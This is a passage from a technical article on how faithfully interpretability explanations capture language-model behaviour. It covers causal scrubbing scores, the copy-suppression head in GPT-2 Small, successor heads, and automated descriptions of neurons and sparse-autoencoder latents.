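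To see why, suppose that the model from the earlier example improved during training according to $L(C) = 3.0\,(C/C_{\text{full}})^{-0.05}$, an invented curve in which each reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. A loss of 3.2 then corresponds to about 28% of the full compute. Halving the remaining error, to a loss of 3.1, raises that share to 52%, while loss recovered against the zero-ablation baseline rises only from 96% to 98%.

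This avoids the arbitrary baseline, but the score then depends on the training curve, and the measure doesn't suit small components. If removing one head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.01, the model without the head still scores 94% on the same curve, so a completely useless explanation of the head would also score 94%. The measure works better for replacements of a whole layer or the whole stream.

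### Errors that cancel

The two scores can differ for the same explanation because effects can cancel in an average loss but not in KL divergence. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens and a sample of two positions, the intact model might give the true token a probability of 0.5 at the first position and 0.2 at the second, while the explained replacement gives it 0.2 and then 0.5. The average loss is 1.15 in both cases, so loss recovered and pretraining compute recovered are both 100% against any baseline. The average KL divergence, however, is 0.21. If fully ablating the component gives a KL divergence of 0.42, the effect explained is 50%.

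There is still a case for using loss, because someone who wants to know why a model predicts text well may not care about reproducing the noise in its predictions. KL divergence penalises any departure from the original predictions, even a failure to reproduce that noise. Even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, has predictions for an explanation to match.

KL divergence also misses some cancellations. If an explanation omits two parts that push the same prediction in opposite directions by equal amounts, the output stays the same and the measure detects neither omission. Redwood Research describes a related case in which a circuit suppresses a useful heuristic, as the negative name movers do on the IOI task. On inputs where the heuristic works, suppressing it only makes the prediction worse. An explanation that omits the suppression will therefore overstate the heuristic's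 contribution, which can hide the omission of another part that improves the prediction.

Resampling can also inflate the score. If two noisy terms in the model rise and fall together, drawing them from separate inputs makes their sum less variable. The scrubbed model then has less interference than the real one and scores better than it should. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add true details to a hypothesis, choosing those that change its score most, but had not worked out how to do this in general.

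### Components that compensate

Whole layers can compensate for an ablation, much as the backup heads do on the IOI task. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when an attention layer is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. As a result, two measures of a layer's importance, its direct contribution to the output and the change in the output when it is ablated, agree much less than one would expect.

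McDougall and colleagues show that copy suppression also compensates for ablations on the IOI task. The negative heads lower a name's score in response to the name movers, so ablating the name movers also removes that penalty, which offsets part of the damage. For each later head, they measured how much its contribution to the logit difference changed after the name movers were ablated. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

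Compensation by other heads can raise or lower a coverage score. Suppose that, without compensation, fully ablating a component would do damage of 1.0 and replacing it with its explanation would do damage of 0.2, for a score of 80%. If other heads make up for half the damage from ablation but none of the damage from the replacement, the score falls to 60%. If they make up for all the damage from the replacement, the score rises to 100%, although part of the recovery came from the other heads and not from the explanation. Counting only the component's direct contribution to the output avoids this problem but ignores its effects through later layers.

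### Disputes over what the scores mean

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices change the published score of 87% for the IOI circuit. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they kept to the token positions in the original circuit. Ablating at every position gave lower scores. The original score divides one average by another, and calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging those percentages raised the score substantially.

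Scores for individual prompts varied even more. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Presumably the intact model scored the two names almost equally on those prompts, so the divisor was close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method partly defines the task. They show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs at each position the share of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Both circuits are correct, and the researchers recommend stating exactly which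 task a circuit is supposed to perform.

An explanation tested on broad text has to account for more of what the model does, because resampling or averaging over all kinds of text preserves much less than doing so within one sentence template.

A few months after causal scrubbing was published, one of the researchers who developed it wrote in the discussion below the post that he had been wrong to think he knew what "loss explained" meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. But with scores as low as theirs, he thought you couldn't tell from the percentage whether an explanation was good enough to be useful or so incomplete as to be worthless. He proposed using the score to search for explanations but judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

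Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later said the metric was still the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". He blamed the low scores on the explanations and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Redwood gave up interpretability work a few months after the results, partly because of them.

Others in the discussion disagreed about what a low score means. One commenter worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a real circuit. Another pointed out that it had worked reasonably well on many toy models, and that the published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well when he scrubbed it himself.

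## One attention head explained across the training distribution

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small is one of the two negative name movers in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), where it lowers the score of the correct name. It is hard to understand from that task alone why a head would make the right answer less likely, so McDougall and colleagues studied what the head does on OpenWebText. They concluded that it has one main role across the training distribution, which they call copy suppression, and that this role accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. They knew of no equally comprehensive earlier account of a language model component.

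### How copy suppression works

Without head 10.7, GPT-2 Small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love". The head prevents this in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. Here, they write a prediction of "love" into the residual stream at "and".
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the stream at "and" that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, including "war".

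McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the earlier layers predict. This technique multiplies the residual stream partway through the model by the final matrix, as if there were no more layers, to get logits.

The first test checked whether the three steps occur on real text. It used a sample from the 5% of completions where the head reduced the loss most. A completion counted as copy suppression if a token already in the text was among the ten that the earlier layers predicted most strongly, the two that the head attended to most, and the ten that the head suppressed most. In the sample, 80% of completions qualified. For example, in a passage about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess" passwords, the head suppressed a repeat of "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess", where the actual next word was "passwords". The sample contains only completions where the head helps, so it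 can't show what the head does elsewhere.

### Evidence from the weights

An attention head's weights consist of a query-key (QK) matrix, which determines where the head attends, and an output-value (OV) matrix, which determines what it writes once it attends there. Neither matrix depends on the input text, so the researchers could check both for every token in the vocabulary.

They represented each token by what the first MLP block outputs for it, because later layers of GPT-2 Small seem to identify tokens mainly from that output. Deleting the original token vectors from the stream after this block even lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. With $W_E$ for the matrix of token vectors and $W_U$ for the final matrix, the effect of the head's output on the logits is

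$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

This is a table with 50,257 rows and columns. Each column lists how attending to one token changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. If the head does copy suppression, the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own logit, should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. The least suppressed tokens are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

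The pattern also holds on real text. In OpenWebText, when the head gave an earlier token at least 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Often it was in the top ten but not first, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap". The head therefore probably does a little more than suppress exact copies.

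The corresponding table for attention is

$$W_U \, W_{QK} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row of the matrix corresponds to one predicted token and lists how strongly the direction representing that prediction in the residual stream would make the head attend to every token. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens. For example, if earlier layers predict "love", the head attends to "love" more than to any other token.

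The head seems to respond to predictions rather than match the current token to earlier copies of itself. Such matching could also have explained this result, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them. But when McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction in the query with the representation of the token itself, the matching token ranked much lower.

Both tables assume that the stream holds one prediction and that each earlier position holds information about one token. Neither assumption is true in an ordinary run of the model, so we can't tell from the weights how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains.

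### Keeping only copy suppression

To measure that, the researchers built a replacement for the head that keeps copy suppression and removes as much as possible of everything else. The head's output at a position $D$ is a sum over the earlier positions $S$ and $D$ itself:

$$o_D = \sum_S a_{DS} \, r_S$$

Here $a_{DS}$ is the attention weight from $D$ to $S$, and $r_S$ is the head's output if it attended only to $S$. The replacement changes this sum in two ways.

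The output part keeps only the component of $r_S$ that lowers the logit of the token at $S$. If $\hat{u}_S$ is the direction of length one that raises that logit, then

$$r_S \;\to\; \min(0,\; r_S \cdot \hat{u}_S)\, \hat{u}_S$$

The replacement removes the head's effects on other tokens and any boost to the token itself. The attention part keeps the contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the earlier layers predict most strongly at $D$, and replaces all the others with their averages. In the "love and war" example, the replacement keeps the suppression of "love" and little else.

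The score is the effect explained, with mean ablation of the head's direct contribution to the output as the baseline.

| Replacement | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention part only | 95.2% |
| Output part only | 81.1% |
| Both parts | 76.9% |
| Both parts, on the 1% of completions where ablating the head changes the prediction most | 88.1% |

Most of the shortfall in the score comes from the output part, so the head must affect the logits in some way besides lowering the logit of the token it attends to. Some of this effect is probably the suppression of variants such as "prison". The combined score is close to the product of the separate scores (77.2%), as it was for the induction heads tested with causal scrubbing. The explanation works best on completions where the head has the largest effect, and its failures are concentrated in the many completions where the head makes little difference.

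### What the 76.9% leaves out

The score covers only the head's direct path to the output. Ablating this path raised the model's loss by 0.0102 nats, while ablating all the indirect paths through later layers raised it by 0.0016, so the omission is fairly small. Up to half of the indirect effect passes through head 11.10, the other negative name mover. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, head 11.10 has less of a prediction left to suppress.

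A more serious gap is that the replacement reuses the head's real attention weights for the source tokens that remain after filtering. The explanation therefore gets credit for how strongly the head suppresses each token without predicting it. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge this.

They also tried a stricter test. They left the head's output alone and recomputed its attention to each token using only the direction in the residual stream that represents a prediction of that token. This explained 25% of the effect. They then added the directions for related tokens and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers in total. This explained 61% of the effect on text they had not used for fitting.

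Something else in the stream must therefore help control the head's attention, and the researchers don't know what it represents. In 39 of the 57 worst failures of the improved version, the head attended most to a capitalised word. The researchers suspect that these are still cases of copy suppression that their method missed. In a post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing call this their main limitation. They had long believed that the prediction direction was the head's main input, because they had only run experiments that made it look that way.

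The figure also depends on the choice of KL divergence. The replacement preserves 82% of the head's effect on average loss, but the head worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them, and these effects cancel in an average. When the researchers instead used the absolute change in loss on each completion, the share fell to 45%. It rose only to 73.3% in the percentile with the most extreme changes in loss.

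Part of the gap between 76.9% and 45% may arise because KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.0001 and the replacement gives it 0.0002, the loss changes by 0.69 nats but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. Copy suppression by definition concerns tokens that earlier layers predict strongly, so an explanation based on it is likely to miss the head's effect on improbable tokens, and that omission adds little to the KL divergence.

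To see how high a wrong explanation could score, the researchers applied the same kind of ablation to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored over 50%. One version of the ablation kept only suppression, while another also kept boosts to the attended token, and ordinary copying heads would naturally do well on the second. Still, zero is the wrong baseline for the 76.9%, because the ablation evidently preserves much of what a late attention head does even when copy suppression isn't its job.

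The researchers also arrived at the ablation by trial and error. They repeatedly ran a version on OpenWebText, looked for cases that seemed to be copy suppression but that it failed to preserve, and adjusted the ablation. This is how they discovered that the head also suppresses variants of a token. Trial and error is a sensible way to find out what a head does, but it gave them several chances to fit the explanation to the text they finally scored it on.

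I still think the main claim is right, but I read the 76.9% as measuring which tokens the head suppresses, not how much it suppresses them.

### One mechanism behind several findings

Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct answer on the IOI task. The name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence, so the head suppresses it. The mechanism is not specific to names or indirect objects.

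Researchers at Anthropic had earlier described "anti-induction" heads. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, these heads attend to the earlier "Obama" and make it less likely to be predicted next. McDougall and colleagues suspected that this was copy suppression too, since induction heads would already have predicted "Obama". They scored heads from several families of models on anti-induction, using repeated sequences of random tokens, and on suppressing the correct name in IOI. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and McDougall and colleagues reported that head 10.7 scored highest on both. Random tokens have none of the grammar or meaning of IOI sentences, so a head that behaves the same way on both probably isn't using the details of either task.

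A third line of work concerned facts. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 stood out for favouring the true answer, but both attended mainly to the false one.

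This could mean that the two heads detect falsehoods or that they merely suppress copying. If they merely suppress copying, they should also suppress a true answer that has already appeared in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B and found that strengthening such heads can also inhibit correct facts. In GPT-2, the heads also kept favouring the same answers when "Redefine" was replaced with phrases such as "This is true". Strengthening these heads therefore makes the model more accurate only when the prompt is wrong.

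In the same study, Campregher and colleagues report that the heads' effect depends on the subject matter, and that heads in the larger model are more specialised. This variation makes it harder to describe copy suppression as a single uniform mechanism, and an account that omits the strength of the effect would miss it.

### How far copy suppression extends to other models

Head 10.7 may be unusually easy to explain. McDougall and colleagues write in their post that no other head they examined was as clean. The weight test for attention picked out two heads in GPT-2 Medium, both among the three that worked most strongly against the right answer on IOI. Copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, though more weakly. The researchers found it in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters too, but each head had a much smaller effect. Some of the Llama heads suppressed copying on ordinary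 text but not on random repeated tokens. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them.

They also don't know why training produces such heads. Earlier layers may copy too readily, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and later heads may correct for this. Or the heads may guard against overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this could be a side effect of suppressing copies.

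### Successor heads

*Successor Heads* studies attention heads that turn an item in a series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". The researchers tested heads by calculating from the weights how attending to each token changes the logits. A head passes the test on "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes on over half the tokens in eight kinds of series, including numbers, months and letters. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They then examined one head on broad text, with a much less tidy result.

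They then analysed the strongest one in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0. A sparse autoencoder trained on the tokens' representations yielded ten features, one for each final digit. The tokens "2", "32", "second" and "February" share a feature because each one's position in its series ends in 2. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 makes the head favour "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They did not work for days or letters.

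This is a detailed explanation of what the head does with ordered series. To see how much of the head's work it covers, the researchers took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from The Pile and mean-ablated the head's direct effect at every position. They sorted the positions where this raised the loss into four behaviours:

- succession, where the next token follows one of the five tokens that the head attends to most;
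- acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (";
- copying an earlier token;
- "greater than", where the next token comes later in a series but isn't the immediate successor.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss, and 28.7% fitted none of the four categories. Even a complete understanding of succession would therefore leave unexplained more than 60% of what the head contributes on text where it reduces the loss.

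These percentages aren't comparable with the 76.9% for head 10.7. They were calculated by classifying positions by the tokens that occur there, not by replacing the head with a version that keeps only succession. They also exclude every position where the head makes the model's predictions worse.

The division into four may also be too fine. The head's weights favour later items in a series over earlier ones, so after "second" it raises "fourth" more than "first". Succession and "greater than" could therefore be one behaviour described in two ways. However, the ten digit features don't show this preference, so the head must also use other information about order. Acronyms are harder to fit into the same description.

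### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

The most direct way to ask how typical head 10.7 is would be to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* does this in a rougher form. The researchers trained one dictionary per layer on the outputs of its twelve heads, laid end to end. Each dictionary feature $i$ is then a long vector that divides into twelve pieces $d_{i,1}, \dots, d_{i,12}$, one for each head. The share of the feature that belongs to head $k$ is

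$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest shares, read the texts that activate them, and looked for what the features had in common.

The early layers mostly have features for single tokens and pairs of tokens. The top six features of head 0.1 are all versions of "of". More abstract features appear in the middle layers, such as phrases that give reasons (head 7.9), while features in the last layer are again mostly grammatical. Some heads fit one description well, including head 4.11, whose ten features all mark it as a previous-token head.

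The 14 heads whose ten features were all related may still have more than one job. The researchers point out that unrelated features are good evidence that a head has several jobs, but ten related features are only weak evidence that it has one, because features for its other jobs may rank lower. The method also favours features that belong mainly to one head, so it misses anything that several heads do together.

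In one case the survey led to a sharper description, which the researchers then tested without the dictionary. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5 that had looked redundant. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match, completing "A B C … A B" with C but responding much less to a single repeated token. On random sequences, the head's average attention to the token that induction would predict rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 as the match grew longer, while head 5.5 already reached 0.7 with short matches. The researchers then changed the earlier of the two matching tokens in long matches from the training distribution. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

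For most heads, though, the survey gives a label but doesn't measure how much of the head's effect the label accounts for. The dictionaries recover 76% to 99% of the loss, depending on the layer, against the lenient baseline of zero ablation. In samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret 60% to 97%. They also don't explain what determines where the heads attend, which is the same part of head 10.7 that McDougall and colleagues could not fully account for.

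## Written descriptions of every neuron and feature

A few researchers can read the top features of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads by hand, but GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the same family, has 307,200 neurons, and some dictionaries have millions of entries. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and published each description with a score. This covers 100% of the neurons if any description counts as an explanation, but far fewer if a description must also score well.

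### How GPT-4 describes a neuron

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of the training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
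3. Give the description to another copy of GPT-4, without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some new excerpts. This is called simulation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron.

This score measures only whether the description predicts when the neuron is active. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the project, gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The description would be the same whether the neuron was signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences.

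Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, similar to the effect explained for head 10.7. To compute it, they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and used mean ablation as the baseline. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, this score took too many resources to compute widely, so the project mostly relied on the correlation, which seemed a reasonable proxy.

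Over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons are not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons and got an average score of 0.12 for GPT-4's descriptions, although they had to use the weaker GPT-3.5 for the simulation.

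They also tried showing the excerpts in a more readable form. This raised the score of GPT-3.5's descriptions from 0.10 to 0.12 but made no significant difference for GPT-4, so the prompt's layout isn't what limits the stronger model.

Part of the problem is probably that some neurons do several unrelated things, which a short description can't capture. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the search adjusted each one to raise this score, but the gap is large.

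### Strong activations and weak ones

The scores also depend on the text used for the test. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on random excerpts alone and on a mixture of random excerpts and those where the neuron is most active. Atkinson and Feucht call the scores on random text "quite low" and those on the mixture "more encouraging". The mixture helps because many neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activity to predict.

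But the mixture can hide large errors. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", so half of the description is wrong. A typical test has five top excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. The error shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 does, the test has about a 0.05% chance of revealing the error. Otherwise, the description can nearly always get a perfect score.

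Weak activations cause the opposite problem, because the description may leave out most of the cases in which the component is active. The best-known dispute about this concerns a latent (an entry) in a dictionary that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic named the latent after the Golden Gate Bridge, the subject of the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher whose team had trained similar dictionaries objected to the name, estimating by eye from Anthropic's graph that it fits less than 10% of the latent's activations. Anthropic's automated rating of the median text that activates the latent was "irrelevant" to the bridge.

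The objection matters most when a latent is used as an alarm. If a developer shuts a model down whenever a "code error" latent is active, and that latent is also weakly active on many things that aren't code errors, there will be constant false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce them but miss some real errors. The objection matters less for steering, which can push a latent far above its normal range, where the label fits, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate latent.

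One commenter replied that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones raises the model's loss less. The commenter suggested dividing the sum of the bridge-related activations by the sum of all the latent's activations. By that measure, a label that fits few of the cases could still account for most of the total activation.

This is a fair way to count, but the same commenter agreed that the weak activations have some effect on the loss, and that later parts of the model may use them in computations that the label doesn't explain. A figure for how much of this latent's effect comes from its weak activations would settle the question, but nobody in the discussion gave one.

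### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Even the pattern among the texts that most activate a neuron depends on which texts a researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the last layer of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates and described historical events, and the sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

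To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which of the four datasets each set came from, but not whether its sentences were the top ones for a neuron or chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
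| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is little evidence that the direction represents anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same small region of activation space and resemble each other. The datasets also occupy different regions, so each has its own group of sentences at the extreme.

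Some directions do track a property more generally. In any one dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a neuron for 23–30% of the neuron-word pairs tested. But this happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset for only 7.4% of pairs. The researchers recommend testing each description on several datasets, which would catch many of the failures.

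### Precision and recall of a description

A description can go wrong in two ways, and it helps to measure them separately. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of a million. Its description, "days of the week", fits 800 tokens, and the neuron is active on 500 of those. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{500}{800} = 62.5\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{500}{1000} = 50\%$$

Precision is the share of tokens fitting the description that also activate the neuron, and it falls if the description is too broad. Recall is the share of tokens activating the neuron that also fit the description, and it falls if the description leaves something out. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is the usual summary, and here it is 56%.

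Huang and colleagues found very similar numbers for the best descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. They sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons they counted as scoring at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description. The average precision was 0.64, the recall 0.50 and the F1 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

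They counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. This tends to lower recall, because it includes weak activations that GPT-4 never saw when it wrote the description. It cannot lower precision, yet more than a third of the examples that fit a description did not activate the neuron. Within this group, F1 was almost unrelated to the original score (a correlation of −0.1), although the original scores covered a narrow range.

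Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect the model's behaviour. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect, so the descriptions had failed to identify the more influential neurons.

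Many descriptions are also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". For a neuron described as "mentions of pizza and related food items", somebody has to decide whether lasagne counts before measuring precision or recall.

### Detection scores for dictionary latents

Later work mostly describes the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheap pipeline for this, which could describe a million latents for about $200. A latent is typically active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so they argue that a description's main job is to separate the contexts where the latent is active from the rest. Two of their scores test this directly:

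- detection, where a language model reads the description and judges whether a whole passage activates the latent;
- fuzzing, where the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent.

For each latent, they used 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't, so guessing would be right half the time. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings of the descriptions (0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

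The tests confirmed the concern about strong activations. Descriptions written only from the top examples were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the latent, but they failed more often on passages that activate it weakly. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activations scored higher on average, but some were very broad. One begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits a large part of English text, yet it scored 0.68 on detection, compared with 0.95 for a description of feminine pronouns and nouns.

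Latents scored significantly higher than neurons. But some latents are hard to describe by the text that activates them and easier by their effect on the output. One makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

The dataset also determines which latents get a description. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in ten million tokens of web text. In a dataset closer to the one used to train the dictionary, the share fell to 1%.

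Typical scores are similar in other work. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing in a small Llama model, with an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64.

That precision depends on how many active passages the test includes. If half the passages are active, these figures imply 64 correct detections and about 11 false alarms for every 100 passages of each kind. If the latent were active in only one passage in 1,000, as might happen in ordinary text, the same error rates would give an average of 0.64 correct detections and about 110 false alarms per 1,000 passages, a precision of about 0.6%. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the pipeline, warns that its scores are biased toward recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision.

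Higher scores have appeared since, but they usually apply to selected latents. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of units from a medical retrieval model and predicted whether each would activate on a passage. Their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and were right for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 units came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result shows that a good description can be useful to people, but not how many units have one. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out latents whose strongest activations mix unrelated meanings, and any score computed after such a filter would exclude the latents that are hardest to describe.

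Which latents appear best described can also depend on the scoring method. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests nested dictionaries, which are trained to put the most useful latents first. The average simulation score rose from 0.57 for the outermost group to 0.74 for the innermost. On fuzzing, however, the nested dictionaries did slightly worse than the alternatives. Their scores were good for the first latents but dropped quickly after that.

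*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still follows the older practice of describing each component from the documents that activate it most strongly, though it then tests the descriptions on documents with a range of activation strengths.

### Replacing a layer with its descriptions

If the descriptions of a layer's latents were complete, someone who had only the descriptions could work out what the layer does on any text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with the MLP block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They first trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what a layer computes. It had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active at each token. Then they rewrote it:

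1. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent from texts that activate it.
2. For each test passage, Llama 3 8B read each description in turn and rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token.
3. A calibration step adjusted the ratings for each latent so that their overall distribution matched that of its real activations.
4. The 32 highest predictions replaced the real activations, and the rest of the model ran as usual.

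This took about 327 million separate predictions over 10,000 passages. Paulo and Belrose compared the resulting loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia-160M, saved during training. This comparison is similar to measuring pretraining compute recovered, but is approximate because the loss on these passages didn't fall steadily during training.

| MLP block replaced by | Share of training data at which the original model had a similar loss |
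|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from descriptions | 10–15% |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | About the same as with descriptions |
| Predicted activations without calibration | Barely trained |

On this test, a full set of written descriptions did about as well as deleting the layer. The descriptions recovered close to 0% of the loss, measured against a zero-ablation baseline. The 10–15% shouldn't count as partial success, since removing the block gives a similar figure. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results.

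Replacing only some of the latents didn't help much. When Paulo and Belrose started with the latents that had the best detection scores, the loss was only slightly lower than if they had set those latents to zero. When they chose the latents at random, it was higher.

The main reason is the number of false alarms. The simulator correctly identified about 80% of inactive latents. Only 32 of the 32,768 latents are active at each token, so this error rate produces around 6,500 false alarms per token. Even a simulator that was right 99% of the time would produce over 300. Calibration removes most of the false alarms, but it also sets many correct predictions to zero.

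The claim that most features are interpretable is therefore limited. It may be true in the sense that a reader can find a pattern in the texts that activate a latent, or can use the latent's description to identify active examples better than chance when half the examples are active. Neither requires the description to rule out the thousands of other places where the latent might be active but isn't, though the layer's computation depends on the latent being inactive there.

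The experiment has weaknesses that make the descriptions look worse than they are. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and a more capable one might predict activations better from the same descriptions. The transcoder alone had already made the rewritten model much worse. The calibration was rough because it used 10,000 predictions per latent, and the average latent is active on only one token in 1,024, or about ten times in that sample. When Paulo and Belrose used the empirical distribution of activations as the target instead, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero. They expect that about 100,000 passages would give an equally good match, but they didn't have the resources to check.

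## How much of a model sparse dictionaries capture, and which concepts they miss

When Paulo and Belrose rewrote a layer in natural language, the transcoder alone caused much of the damage. Describing a dictionary's latents can't recover what the dictionary has lost, so the size of that loss matters.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

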